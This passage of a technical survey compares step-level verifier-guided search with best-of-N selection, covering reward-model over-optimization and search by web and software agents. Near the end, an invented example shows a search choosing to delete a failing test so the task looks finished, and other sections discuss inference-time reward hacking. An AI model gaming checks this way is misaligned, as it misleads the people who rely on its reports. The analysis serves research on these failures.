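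Greedy selection is more sensitive to the same error because it depends only on which score is higher, while a sampler changes its probabilities in proportion to the error. However small ε is, step-level best-of-4 would choose a whenever at least one of its four candidates was an a, which is 80% of the time. With exact scores, a and b would tie, and it would choose a about 49% of the time.

### Values that arrive a step late

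The second example has two possible steps, 0 and 1, which the base model writes equally often. The goal favours outputs with many 1s, and the ideal sampler writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's values are exact but one step late, so each prefix gets the correct score for the prefix without its latest step.

All the candidates for the next step extend the same prefix, so the verifier gives them all the same score. The method then writes 1s half the time, as the base model would, even though no score is wrong by more than a factor of two. The ticket problem is similar, since the verifier's score dropped only at the step after the misreading.

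A beam can use late information of this kind. Suppose a beam of width 4 generates four continuations of each prefix. The late scores are highest for all four continuations of the prefix whose last step was best, so the beam keeps those four. It makes each decision one round late, and only the final step goes unguided. Longer delays would need a wider beam, since the beam has to keep the alternatives until their scores differ.

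Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that backtracks at random. They also trained value functions on sampled completions for the three-letter task. With these value functions, the step-by-step sampler ended up further from the target than their algorithm did, especially on long outputs. This suggests that errors from training compound too, not just errors that the researchers put in by hand.

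### When errors do not amplify

The errors don't compound if the verifier's scores are the exact value function of some other goal. Each prefix's score then equals the average score one step later, with next steps sampled from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a verifier consistent.

The reason is a cancellation. At each step, the sampler divides the chosen prefix's score by the average score of all the possible next prefixes. With a consistent verifier, that average is the score of the prefix before it. When we multiply the steps together, every intermediate score cancels and the probability of an output y is

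p(y) · V(y) / V(empty prefix).

Only the first and last scores remain. If each is wrong by a factor of at most 1 + ε, the output's probability is wrong by a factor of at most (1 + ε)², however long the output is.

The verifier in the three-letter example fails this condition at every step. The average score one step later is always too high by a factor of 1 + ε/2, but the prefix's own score is too high by a factor of 1 + ε if the prefix ends in a, and exact if it ends in b.

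Training a PRM to predict scores directly doesn't guarantee that the scores are consistent, but some other methods learn values indirectly, in a form that does. Rohatgi and colleagues think this may explain why such values have seemed to guide generation better, though they may be harder to learn. A consistent verifier can still reward the wrong thing, such as confident wording, and the search will then accurately produce a distribution that favors it.

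### Exact values can still mislead a beam

Beam search can fail even when its verifier's values are exact. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability. If the first step is 1, the output gets a small reward of 2^(1 − T/2) whatever follows. If the first step is 0, it gets a reward of 1 if the second half is all 0s, and no reward otherwise.

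With T = 20, starting with 1 guarantees a reward of 1/512. Starting with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a reward of 1, because the base model picks the last ten steps at random. During the first ten steps, every prefix that starts with 1 has twice the value of every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth step, there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, and a beam of width 512 or less can fill up with them. In general, the width has to exceed 2^(T/2 − 1), which grows exponentially with T. A narrower beam gets 1/512, while sampling in proportion to the base model's probability times the reward gets more than 1/3 on average.

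Greedy search misses the best output because the values assume that the base model will finish each prefix on its own. A search that kept a prefix starting with 0 could easily finish it, because in the second half the verifier would score every correct 0 higher. If the values instead gave the best reward still reachable from each prefix, greedy search would find the best output. A PRM trained on the base model's completions also estimates how well the base model would do alone, so it can underrate an approach that the base model usually fails to finish but that search could complete.

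This counterexample relies on partial credit. If every output is either right or wrong, a prefix's exact value is the base model's chance of success from there, which is the average of its chances after each possible next step. At least one next step must be as good as that average. A greedy search that compared all the next steps could always avoid a lower value, and it would finish with a right answer whenever the base model had any chance of one. In practice, a search compares only a few samples with inexact scores, so it has no such guarantee, but the example is still weak evidence against beam search on mathematics problems.

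### When beam search provably works

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. Each step of its search adds one token, and a prefix's score is its log-probability under the base model rather than a PRM score. The search estimates this log-probability by drawing n samples for the next token. A reward model chooses among the b complete outputs only at the end.

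They assume that each problem has one best output and that the reward model is accurate on average and on that output. Their most important assumption, prefix competitiveness, concerns the base model. Let s* be the first t tokens of the best output and s any other prefix of the same length. For every such s and every t,

(1/t) · [ln p(s*) − ln p(s)] ≥ κ,

for some κ above zero. The best output must be ahead of every rival in probability at every length.

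This is a very strong assumption. When a prefix differs from the best output only at its last token, the assumption requires the right token to be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any alternative, so a model that wrote its most probable token at each step would produce the best output without any search. He and colleagues assume that the search can draw samples but has no access to the probabilities, so their theorem is mainly about how many samples it takes to identify the most probable path.

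Even then, ordinary beam search can need many samples. Let C be 1 divided by the lowest probability the base model gives to any right token. He et al. construct a case where a search with up to C²/16 samples per prefix loses the best output at least half the time. With C = 50, that is up to 156 samples. Lucky draws make some very rare tokens look more probable than they are, and enough of these tokens can push the right prefix out of the beam. This is the same inflated maximum as before, although the search uses no learned verifier until the end.

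Their remedy is to discard tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold. If n is large enough, the chance of losing the best output is then at most

T · exp(−n/(2CT²)) + (2C/b) · exp(−κ²n/(48C)).

The first term covers right tokens that fall below the threshold, and the second covers right prefixes that drop out of the beam. Both terms shrink exponentially as n grows, so a moderate increase in samples can offset the extra steps. More samples wouldn't correct a PRM that overrates a wrong step every time.

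The number of samples needed grows polynomially with length, whereas best-of-N may need exponentially many outputs. If each right token has a probability of one half, for example, the best 20-token output appears about once in a million samples. Even so, getting the guarantee's first term below 1% in this case takes about 12,000 samples per prefix. The ideal threshold depends on the probability of the right token, which is unknown in a real search, so He and colleagues propose an approximate one.

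Length still has an exponential effect on the final choice. The full guarantee on lost reward includes a term equal to twice the reward model's typical error multiplied by 1/√p(y*), where y* is the best output. In the 20-token example, 1/√p(y*) is 1,024, so keeping this term below 0.1 requires a typical error below about 0.00005. He and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

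Joo and Klabjan's result doesn't apply to the guarantee because no PRM prunes the prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues' beam example also falls outside the guarantee, because its base model gives all prefixes of the same length equal probability, which makes κ zero. Without prefix competitiveness, as He and colleagues also show, a beam of width 1 can lose the best output at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws. They acknowledge that their method depends on probable prefixes leading to high rewards. In the perplexity experiments of Dalal and colleagues, which also favoured probable text, wider beams didn't clearly help.

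The main experiments by He and colleagues use a simulated language model. When each step had a 0.8 probability of success, the accuracy of best-of-N and majority voting fell quickly as outputs got longer, while beam search held up better. This matches the theory, but a simulation can't show how often real problems meet the theory's assumptions.

### Deeper search in games and reinforcement learning

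Researchers studying game-playing programs had found much earlier that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions. A typical program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. Dana Nau (1983), in *Decision Quality as a Function of Search Depth on Game Trees*, proved that for a large class of games, looking further ahead makes the program more likely to choose a wrong move, unless the search reaches the end of the game. He called this effect pathology.

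A simple model shows how errors can grow as a program searches deeper. Suppose each player always has two moves, and the positions at the bottom of the search are independently wins or losses. A position is lost only if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so misjudging either move is enough to make a lost position look won. Errors in the other direction partly cancel out, but not enough to stop the overall error rate from rising. If 62% of positions are wins for the player about to move, that share stays the same at every level. With a scoring function that is wrong 5% of the time, the program then misjudges 7% of positions when it looks two moves ahead, 11% at four and 20% at eight.

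Deeper search nevertheless helps in chess. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau traced the difference partly to whether neighbouring positions have similar values. In the game where he found that deeper search led to worse decisions, these values were unrelated. When he changed the game to make them similar, the problem disappeared. Scores that become more accurate near the end of a game also help, much as they would in beam search with lookahead. The analogy with language models is limited, because a search over reasoning steps has no opponent.

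A closer precedent comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to programs already trained to play Atari video games. The search used the game's exact future states and rewards, and the trained value function scored the positions at the end of each branch. The programs often played worse with the search than without it.

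The value function was trained mostly on situations that the program's own choices led to. A full tree search also reaches situations that the program would normally avoid, where the value estimates are much less accurate. As the tree gets deeper, the number of these branches grows exponentially, and taking the maximum favours the ones that the value function overrates most. When the researchers penalised branches that the program had rarely explored in training, search improved the program's play, often more than doubling its scores. A language-model search has some protection because it chooses only among steps that the base model writes, but repeated selection can still lead it to prefixes unlike those in the PRM's training data.

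## Selecting at every step compared with selecting once

Best-of-N can't discard a viable prefix at an early step, but it still favours outputs the verifier overrates. Comparing it fairly with step-level search requires measuring how much harm the same verifier errors do in each.

### How best-of-N over-optimizes

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which are outcome verifiers trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then used best-of-N to select replies by a small model's score and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

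As N grew, true quality rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the base model followed the formula

d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The formula implies that quality declines slowly past the peak, because the divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its divergence. If quality peaks at N = 54 (about 3 nats), it doesn't fall back to the base model's level until 12 nats, or an N of about 440,000. For step-level best-of-4, the upper bound on divergence is already 12.7 nats after 20 selections. But its quality can't be read off the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL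 to compare methods, because reinforcement learning had a much larger KL than best-of-N for the same change in quality.

How much selection a reward model can support also depends on its training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simple model the gain is at most roughly proportional to √min(K, ln M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K passes ln M, more selection gains nothing. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. This formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

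Best-of-N can do badly at large N even when the reward model's average error is small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct a case in which it falls short of the best achievable result by an amount proportional to √N times the reward model's typical error. In their case, the reward model is wrong about an output that the base model writes with probability 3/N. Such an output appears among N samples 95% of the time. The rarer the output, the larger the error on it can be without raising the average. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 allows an error of 0.1 on an output with probability 1/4, or an error of 1 on an output with probability 1/400.

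Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how average quality changes as best-of-n selects from more outputs. Their theorem allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, although they call the rise and fall "inevitable". Quality rises and then falls if, for example, an output's quality equals its percentile by score, except in the top 5%, where quality is zero. Average quality is then 0.45 for a single output, 0.62 for best-of-4, 0.39 for best-of-16 and 0.04 for best-of-64.

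The theorem rules out a second turning point for any true reward, which is too strong. Suppose outputs are bad below the 90th percentile of the score, good from the 90th to the 99th, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-N then returns a good output 9% of the time at N = 1, 70% at N = 20, 10% at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 100,000. The claim holds for best-of-N if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is probably common. But a developer who sees quality fall can't be certain it will keep falling.

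There is recent evidence of the same rise and fall on mathematics. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K.

### A ceiling instead of a peak

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives no score to maximize, so drawing more samples has a different effect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which run the program on a few chosen inputs. When they checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests, some failed. One was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers, which the first tests missed because they used only whole numbers.

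Accuracy then has a ceiling below 100%, as Agrawal and colleagues found with yes-or-no verifiers. Weaker models had lower ceilings, because more of their accepted programs were wrong. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, even with unlimited samples.

Stroebl and colleagues also report that the best number of attempts is often below 10, depending on how much harm a wrong program does. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was at most 5 for the four models they compared. The best number is low because easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, and a wrong program is more likely to pass on the tasks that remain. If a wrong program does no more harm than no program at all, further attempts can't lower the number of tasks solved.

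*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This and the previous finding can both be true, because one rate is a share of wrong outputs and the other is a share of accepted outputs. Say a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. Then 19% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, only 5% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it makes fewer mistakes even though they are harder to detect. A PRM's error rate measured on one base model's mistakes may therefore be too low for a better model's.

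### When more samples kept helping

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, got much more encouraging results by selecting among complete outputs. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution 50 separate times by trying to rewrite the argument as a theorem with lemmas and looking for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks in which the model judged it correct. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of one another and their answers differed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

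| Problems | One solution | Most common of 200 answers | Best of 200 by self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

These are single runs, and the AIME set is tiny. Still, accuracy had not levelled off at 200 solutions. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. The correct solution scored 98%, and none of those 124 scored above 36%.

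Zhao and colleagues found that, on problems with at least one correct solution, the verifier chose correctly more often as the number of solutions grew. They had expected more solutions to make the choice harder. They think a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is well argued and so easy to check. A larger pool also contains more correct solutions, which is the earlier argument from Bayes' rule.

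The result doesn't show that best-of-N is safe with an ordinary PRM. Each problem took 10,000 checks before any tie-breaks, whereas a PRM scores a solution in one pass. Averaging 50 checks per solution removes most of the random error that produces lucky scores. It can't remove errors that the model makes every time, but few of the highest scores seem to have contained them. On MATH, self-checking without the pairwise comparisons solved 457 problems, slightly fewer than choosing the most common answer did.

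### Spending 80 steps in two ways

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the budget allows 80 candidate steps, enough for four complete solutions or for four candidates at each step. Suppose also that one candidate step in a hundred is wrong but gets the top score of 1.0. Other steps score 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and never reach 1.0.

Either search has a 55% chance of generating at least one of these flawed steps (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). Step-level best-of-4 compares a flawed step only with its three alternatives and always selects the flawed one, so 55% of its solutions contain at least one. In a complete output, the flawed step contributes one of 20 scores, and its effect depends on how the system combines them. The next table shows this effect when the flawed step leaves the other scores unchanged.

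| Method | Solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|
| One output, no selection | 18% |
| Best of 4 outputs, minimum score | 19% |
| Best of 4 outputs, last score | 21% |
| Best of 4 outputs, mean score | 26% |
| Best of 4 outputs, maximum score | 55% |
| Step-level best-of-4 | 55% |

If the output's score is the mean of its step scores, the flawed step adds only 0.01 to it, less than half of that score's standard deviation. If the output takes the score of its last step, the flawed step matters only if it comes last. Taking the maximum step score removes the dilution, but this was also one of the two worst rules in the best-of-8 tests by Cinquin and colleagues.

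Selecting among complete outputs has another advantage if the verifier detects a flaw only later, as in the ticket problem, because best-of-4 still has three other outputs to choose from.

This comparison leaves out ordinary mistakes, which step-level search is meant to avoid. Suppose 98% of the base model's steps keep the solution viable on an easy problem and 90% on a hard one. The flawed steps are still 1% of all steps, and the verifier correctly ranks every other wrong step below every right one. For complete outputs, assume the verifier chooses at random among those without an ordinary mistake, if there are any. The table gives the chance of a correct solution.

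| Candidates (n or N) | Easy, complete outputs | Easy, step by step | Hard, complete outputs | Hard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 79% | 67% | 22% | 57% |
| 4 | 82% | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| 16 | 82% | 4% | 74% | 4% |

On the hard problem, step-level search does much better than best-of-n with two candidates and slightly better with four, even though more than half its four-candidate solutions contain a flawed step. Few complete outputs are correct, so best-of-4 often has no correct output to choose. On the easy problem, step-level search never helps, because the base model makes few ordinary mistakes and flawed steps are as common as on the hard problem. With 16 candidates per step, the search nearly always encounters a flawed step, and it fails on both problems.

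A flaw rate of 1% at every step is a harsh assumption. If it were 0.1%, step-level best-of-4 would solve the hard problem 92% of the time, compared with 40% for best-of-4 over complete outputs. Which method is better therefore depends on the flaw rate, but a rate as low as 0.1% would be hard to detect in an ordinary test of the verifier.

### Head-to-head tests

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 problems from MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exploited it easily, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. They therefore trained another PRM on completions from the base model. Budgets went up to 256 sampled answers. The beam searches made either four continuations of each kept prefix or a number that grew as the square root of the budget.

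With small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse with more budget, while best-of-N did not. In the next two, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group. Except in that group, the results follow the same pattern as the invented example, though the real curves fell much less steeply.

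The outputs give more direct evidence of over-optimization. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Both can get a high score from a PRM without solving the problem, because a repeated true statement contains no error and a short solution has few steps where the PRM could find one.

Beam search with lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues suggest that it exploited the PRM most because it was the most powerful optimizer. But their budget also counts the lookahead steps, so with k = 3 and a budget of 256 the search compares only 64 candidates per round. The smaller pool could also explain the lower accuracy, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

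Cinquin and colleagues ran a broader test on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM designed for it, and tested whether each method differed from best-of-8 across the sets.

| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | – |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes, cumulative score | 71.9% | 0.189 |
| Step-level best-of-6 | 71.6% | 0.043 |
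| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 |
| Step-level best-of-20 | 71.2% | 0.039 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 |

Beam search was not significantly different from best-of-8, but the searches generated much more text. The beam compared up to 24 candidates per round, while best-of-8 compared eight complete outputs, so a comparison with equal amounts of generated text would have favoured best-of-N more. Step-level best-of-n was slightly but significantly worse, and increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't help. The p-value for Monte Carlo tree search is odd because the test uses ranks. The tree search probably did about as well as best-of-8 on most sets and much worse on a few.

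At least one of the eight outputs was right on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM's choices fell about seven percentage points short of what was possible even without search. Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's scores, which are less reliable far from the end of a solution. Best-of-8 with the last score never uses those earlier scores, and Monte Carlo tree search as they ran it also relies on the scores of complete solutions. The solutions found by search were shorter than those from best-of-8, as some were in the PaLM 2 experiments, although a shorter solution can also simply be more direct.

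Chen and colleagues found a different pattern on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Their table includes Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), which splits the beam into separate searches so that one branch can't fill the whole beam.

| Outputs per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
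| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% |

Here beam search matched best-of-N at small budgets and beat it at larger ones, the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the reversal may be partly chance. The two studies also used different base models and PRMs, and with a PRM that had fewer exploitable errors, best-of-N would overtake beam search only at a larger budget. Together, the studies don't establish a general budget at which step-level search stops being worthwhile.

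All of these tests count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty. But in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling*, accuracy still generally rose with N when people also checked the reasoning, so the extra right answers did not all come from faulty reasoning.

The base models in the head-to-head tests all date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model makes fewer ordinary mistakes for step-level search to prevent, which favours best-of-N on the same problems. Harder problems could favour step-level search again.

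### How often to select

A search can also select every few steps. Chen and colleagues varied g, the number of text chunks between verifier calls, and found that the best value depended on the base model. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with g = 3, reaching about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute that ordinary beam search (g = 1) needed for 87.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a larger PRM, did best with g = 2 and got worse at g = 4. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with g = 1.

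Checking less often makes sense if a strong model can usually write several correct chunks in a row. Checking each chunk would then prevent few mistakes and give the verifier more chances to make its own. Longer stretches between checks also let the verifier judge a finished piece of reasoning instead of part of one.

The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks. On AIME, which is harder than MATH, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME may need broader exploration, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. The second explanation fits the finding that PRMs are less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

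The paper also varies g with the difficulty and the budget, choosing its value on 250 separate problems. This gave 90.1% to 90.4% accuracy with 51% to 59% of the compute of ordinary beam search. The headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing g on the test problems, while choosing it on the separate problems gave a gain of at most 3.2 points. The saving in compute is the more convincing result, though part of it comes from pruning before the search extends its prefixes, which any beam search could do.

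### DeepSeek's experience

DeepSeek listed both PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its R1 reasoning model. It gave three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned PRM ends up exploiting it, so the PRM needs retraining, which complicates the process.

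DeepSeek tried a tree search that divided answers into parts and used a value model to guide the search, then trained on the results. Because text offers vastly more continuations than a board game, DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the search then got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one.

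This is mainly about training, though people sometimes cite it as a verdict against step-level search. According to the paper, a PRM is good at reranking complete answers and can help guide a search, and tree search can improve results when the model runs, but the benefit didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale training. Training is also a harder test for a PRM than search is.

DeepSeek instead trained R1 with rewards for correct final answers and for the required format. The model learned to check its work and change course within a single chain of thought. This does part of what a step-level search would do. It also makes steps harder to score, because a wrong step may be one the model is about to abandon.

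### Which method to use

Step-level search has its clearest advantage when correct solutions are rare and the verifier is accurate. If 70% of the base model's steps keep a 20-step solution viable, only about one complete output in 1,250 is right, and finding one takes about 25,000 steps on average. A search with exact values can test each step and redo it when it fails, which takes about 29 steps. No learned PRM provides exact values, but a search that achieves even a small part of this exponential saving can beat best-of-N on hard problems.

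Best-of-N is the safer choice when the base model already solves the problem fairly often, because a few outputs then probably include a correct one and the verifier selects once instead of twenty times. It also suits large budgets better, at least with an exploitable PRM, and the repeated-sampling results of Yu and colleagues also favor it there on coverage. If the PRM is reliable only near the end of a solution, best-of-N can use the last score alone.

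It isn't clear whether extra compute should go to the verifier or the base model. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM applied at every second chunk beat a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM applied at every chunk, but only with large budgets. When they split a fixed compute budget between the two models, beam search did better with a large base model and a small PRM. DVTS generally did better with a small base model and a large PRM, perhaps because its separate branches give a good verifier more to choose from.

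A system can also choose a method for each problem based on its difficulty. When Snell and colleagues used the best method for each difficulty group, they nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the budget, for example 16 answers instead of 64. This worked about as well when they estimated difficulty from the PRM's scores, without knowing the correct answers. At larger budgets, grouping problems by estimated difficulty helped less than grouping them by true difficulty.

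## Search over the actions of agents

A search over mathematical reasoning can return to any prefix, because a prefix is only stored text. An agent is a language model that acts on an environment outside its own text, such as a website or a folder of code. Each step is an action, such as a click or a typed command, and the environment responds with an observation, such as a new page or the command's output. A prefix then includes the record of what the agent has done and seen, which the search can always copy, and the state of the environment, which it sometimes can't.

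The search can get around this in several ways. It can carry out each candidate action and reset the environment in between, or run each one in its own copy of the environment. It can use a model to predict what each action would do. Or the verifier can score the proposed actions before the agent takes any of them, so no action has to be undone.

An early example, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), applied Monte Carlo tree search to agents in simplified environments. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, McAleer and colleagues applied tree search to agents on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and classified-ad sites.

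### A search on a shopping site

Koh and colleagues use a best-first search. The verifier, GPT-4o, reads the task, the screenshots so far and the agent's earlier actions, and judges whether the agent has finished, is on track or has failed. These judgments count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and a page's estimated value is the average of 20 judgments. The base model then proposes up to five actions, the search carries out each one, and the resulting pages join the list of pages to explore. The search stops when a page's estimated value exceeds a threshold or after it has explored 20 pages. The agent then goes to the page with the highest estimated value.

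The next table shows an invented search with three candidates per step. The task is to put the cheapest blue kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres in the basket. For simplicity, the verifier scores each new page at once. (In the real system, a new page keeps its parent's score until its turn comes, which saves resets.)

| Current page | Candidate action | Value of the resulting page |
|---|---|---|
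| Home page | Search for "blue kettle" | 0.60 |
| Home page | Open the Kitchen category | 0.50 |
| Home page | Open the Sale page | 0.30 |
| Search results | Go to the next page of results | 0.40 |
| Search results | Open the cheapest kettle (1.2 litres) | 0.20 |
| Search results | Open an advertised teapot | 0.05 |
| Kitchen category | Filter by colour and capacity | 0.80 |
| Kitchen category | Sort by price | 0.45 |
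| Kitchen category | Open the best-selling kettle | 0.35 |
| Filtered list | Put the cheapest kettle in the basket | 0.95 |
| Filtered list | Open the cheapest kettle's page | 0.80 |
| Filtered list | Sort by rating | 0.55 |

The search box looks best at first, but nothing on the results page scores above 0.40. The Kitchen category, at 0.50, is now the highest-scoring page on the list, so the algorithm goes back to it. Step-level best-of-3 would have continued from the search results.

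To return to a page, Koh and colleagues reset the environment and repeat the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. But this may not undo everything the agent did after leaving that page. Suppose the search had put the 1.2-litre kettle in the basket before returning to the home page. If the shop stores baskets on its server, that kettle stays in the basket, which ends up holding two kettles. Resetting a test site can fix this, but an agent can't reset a real shop.

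### Actions that the search can't undo

Koh and colleagues give the example of placing an order. They suggest blocking such actions in real use, either with fixed rules or with a classifier that predicts them. They add that choosing among complete runs makes the problem worse, because every run has to finish before the verifier can compare them. If five runs each place an order, the user ends up with five orders. Best-of-N was the cautious choice in mathematics, but it isn't cautious here unless each run has its own copy of the environment.

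*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) designs its search to handle irreversible actions. Before an action runs, simple rules flag it as risky, mainly if it presses a button or the Enter key, and the search puts off risky actions where it can. After an action runs, the search checks whether the browser sent the kind of request that changes data on a server. If it did, the search discards every earlier page and starts again from the current one. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to change anything, but a false alarm does little harm.

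Dihan and colleagues' agent backtracks by repeating its earlier actions in a second browser tab and comparing each page with a saved copy. If a page differs, the agent gives up and stays where it was. They call this a reliable backup for irreversible actions that the rules miss, which seems too optimistic. A second tab normally uses the same account on the same server, so repeating a missed action could make the same change twice if the page before it still looks the same.

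Software agents usually work in a Docker container, an isolated environment that holds the code and the programs needed to run it. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain that saving a container in the middle of a task is unreliable, especially when programs are running in the background. Repeating all the actions in a fresh container is slow, and differences in timing and randomness may lead to a different state. They therefore used only search methods that never return to an earlier state.

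Newer tools weaken this objection. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can return an agent's sandbox to an earlier state within milliseconds, or start several copies from one saved state. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the agent saves a checkpoint after each stretch of work and chooses which one to resume from, instead of following a fixed search rule. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an email or payment already sent from the sandbox.

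### Where the scores go wrong

In mathematics, the main risk is that the verifier scores its input incorrectly. With agents, the input may also be unreliable, because it can be a wrong prediction of what an action will do or a real page that the agent has altered.

Values are hard to estimate even when the page is accurate. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that actions are not clearly right or wrong. For example, an agent can correct a bad click with the back button. Opening a login page seems to lead away from the post the agent should comment on, but the agent has to log in before it can comment.

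Koh and colleagues measured how much the value estimate matters on 200 tasks. Without search, the agent succeeded on 24.5% of them. Search raised this to 28.5% with one GPT-4o judgment per page and to 37.0% with the average of 20, so random error in single judgments had lowered the success rate. When they replaced GPT-4o's judgments with the true success check, the search reached 43.5%. A perfect value estimate might do better, because the true check gives no credit for partial progress and so can't be used to choose which unfinished page to explore.

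An agent can predict the results of actions instead of trying them out. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that considers three candidate actions. For each one, a language model predicts what would change on the page, proposes a next action and predicts its result. A language model also scores these predicted sequences, and the agent carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring one.

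In the kettle task, the model might predict a capacity filter that the site doesn't have. The verifier's score would then be accurate for the predicted page but wrong for the real one. Errors compound over the two predicted actions, and choosing the highest of three scores favours the most optimistic predictions. The agent sees the real page after each action, so it can recover from many of these mistakes, but not if the model predicted a confirmation page and the click placed the order immediately.

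An altered observation can mislead even a verifier that reads every page correctly. Suppose a software agent has to fix a program that fails one of its 42 tests because it handles leap years wrongly. The search tries three actions, each in a separate copy of the program, and runs the tests after each.

| Candidate action | Test output | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the rule in one of the two places it appears | 41 passed, 1 failed | 0.60 |
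| Print the date before the test runs | 41 passed, 1 failed | 0.40 |
| Delete the failing test | 41 passed | 0.95 |

Deleting the test leaves the program as wrong as before but makes the task look finished. The test output is accurate, but it no longer provides evidence about leap years. As with the flawed steps in mathematics, comparing more candidates makes the search more likely to choose such an action.

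A verifier that is given the command as well as its output might detect the deletion. Koh and colleagues do give their verifier the agent's earlier actions, but their comparison with the true success check doesn't separate errors caused by altered pages from ordinary misjudgments, so the 6.5-point gap may include both.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

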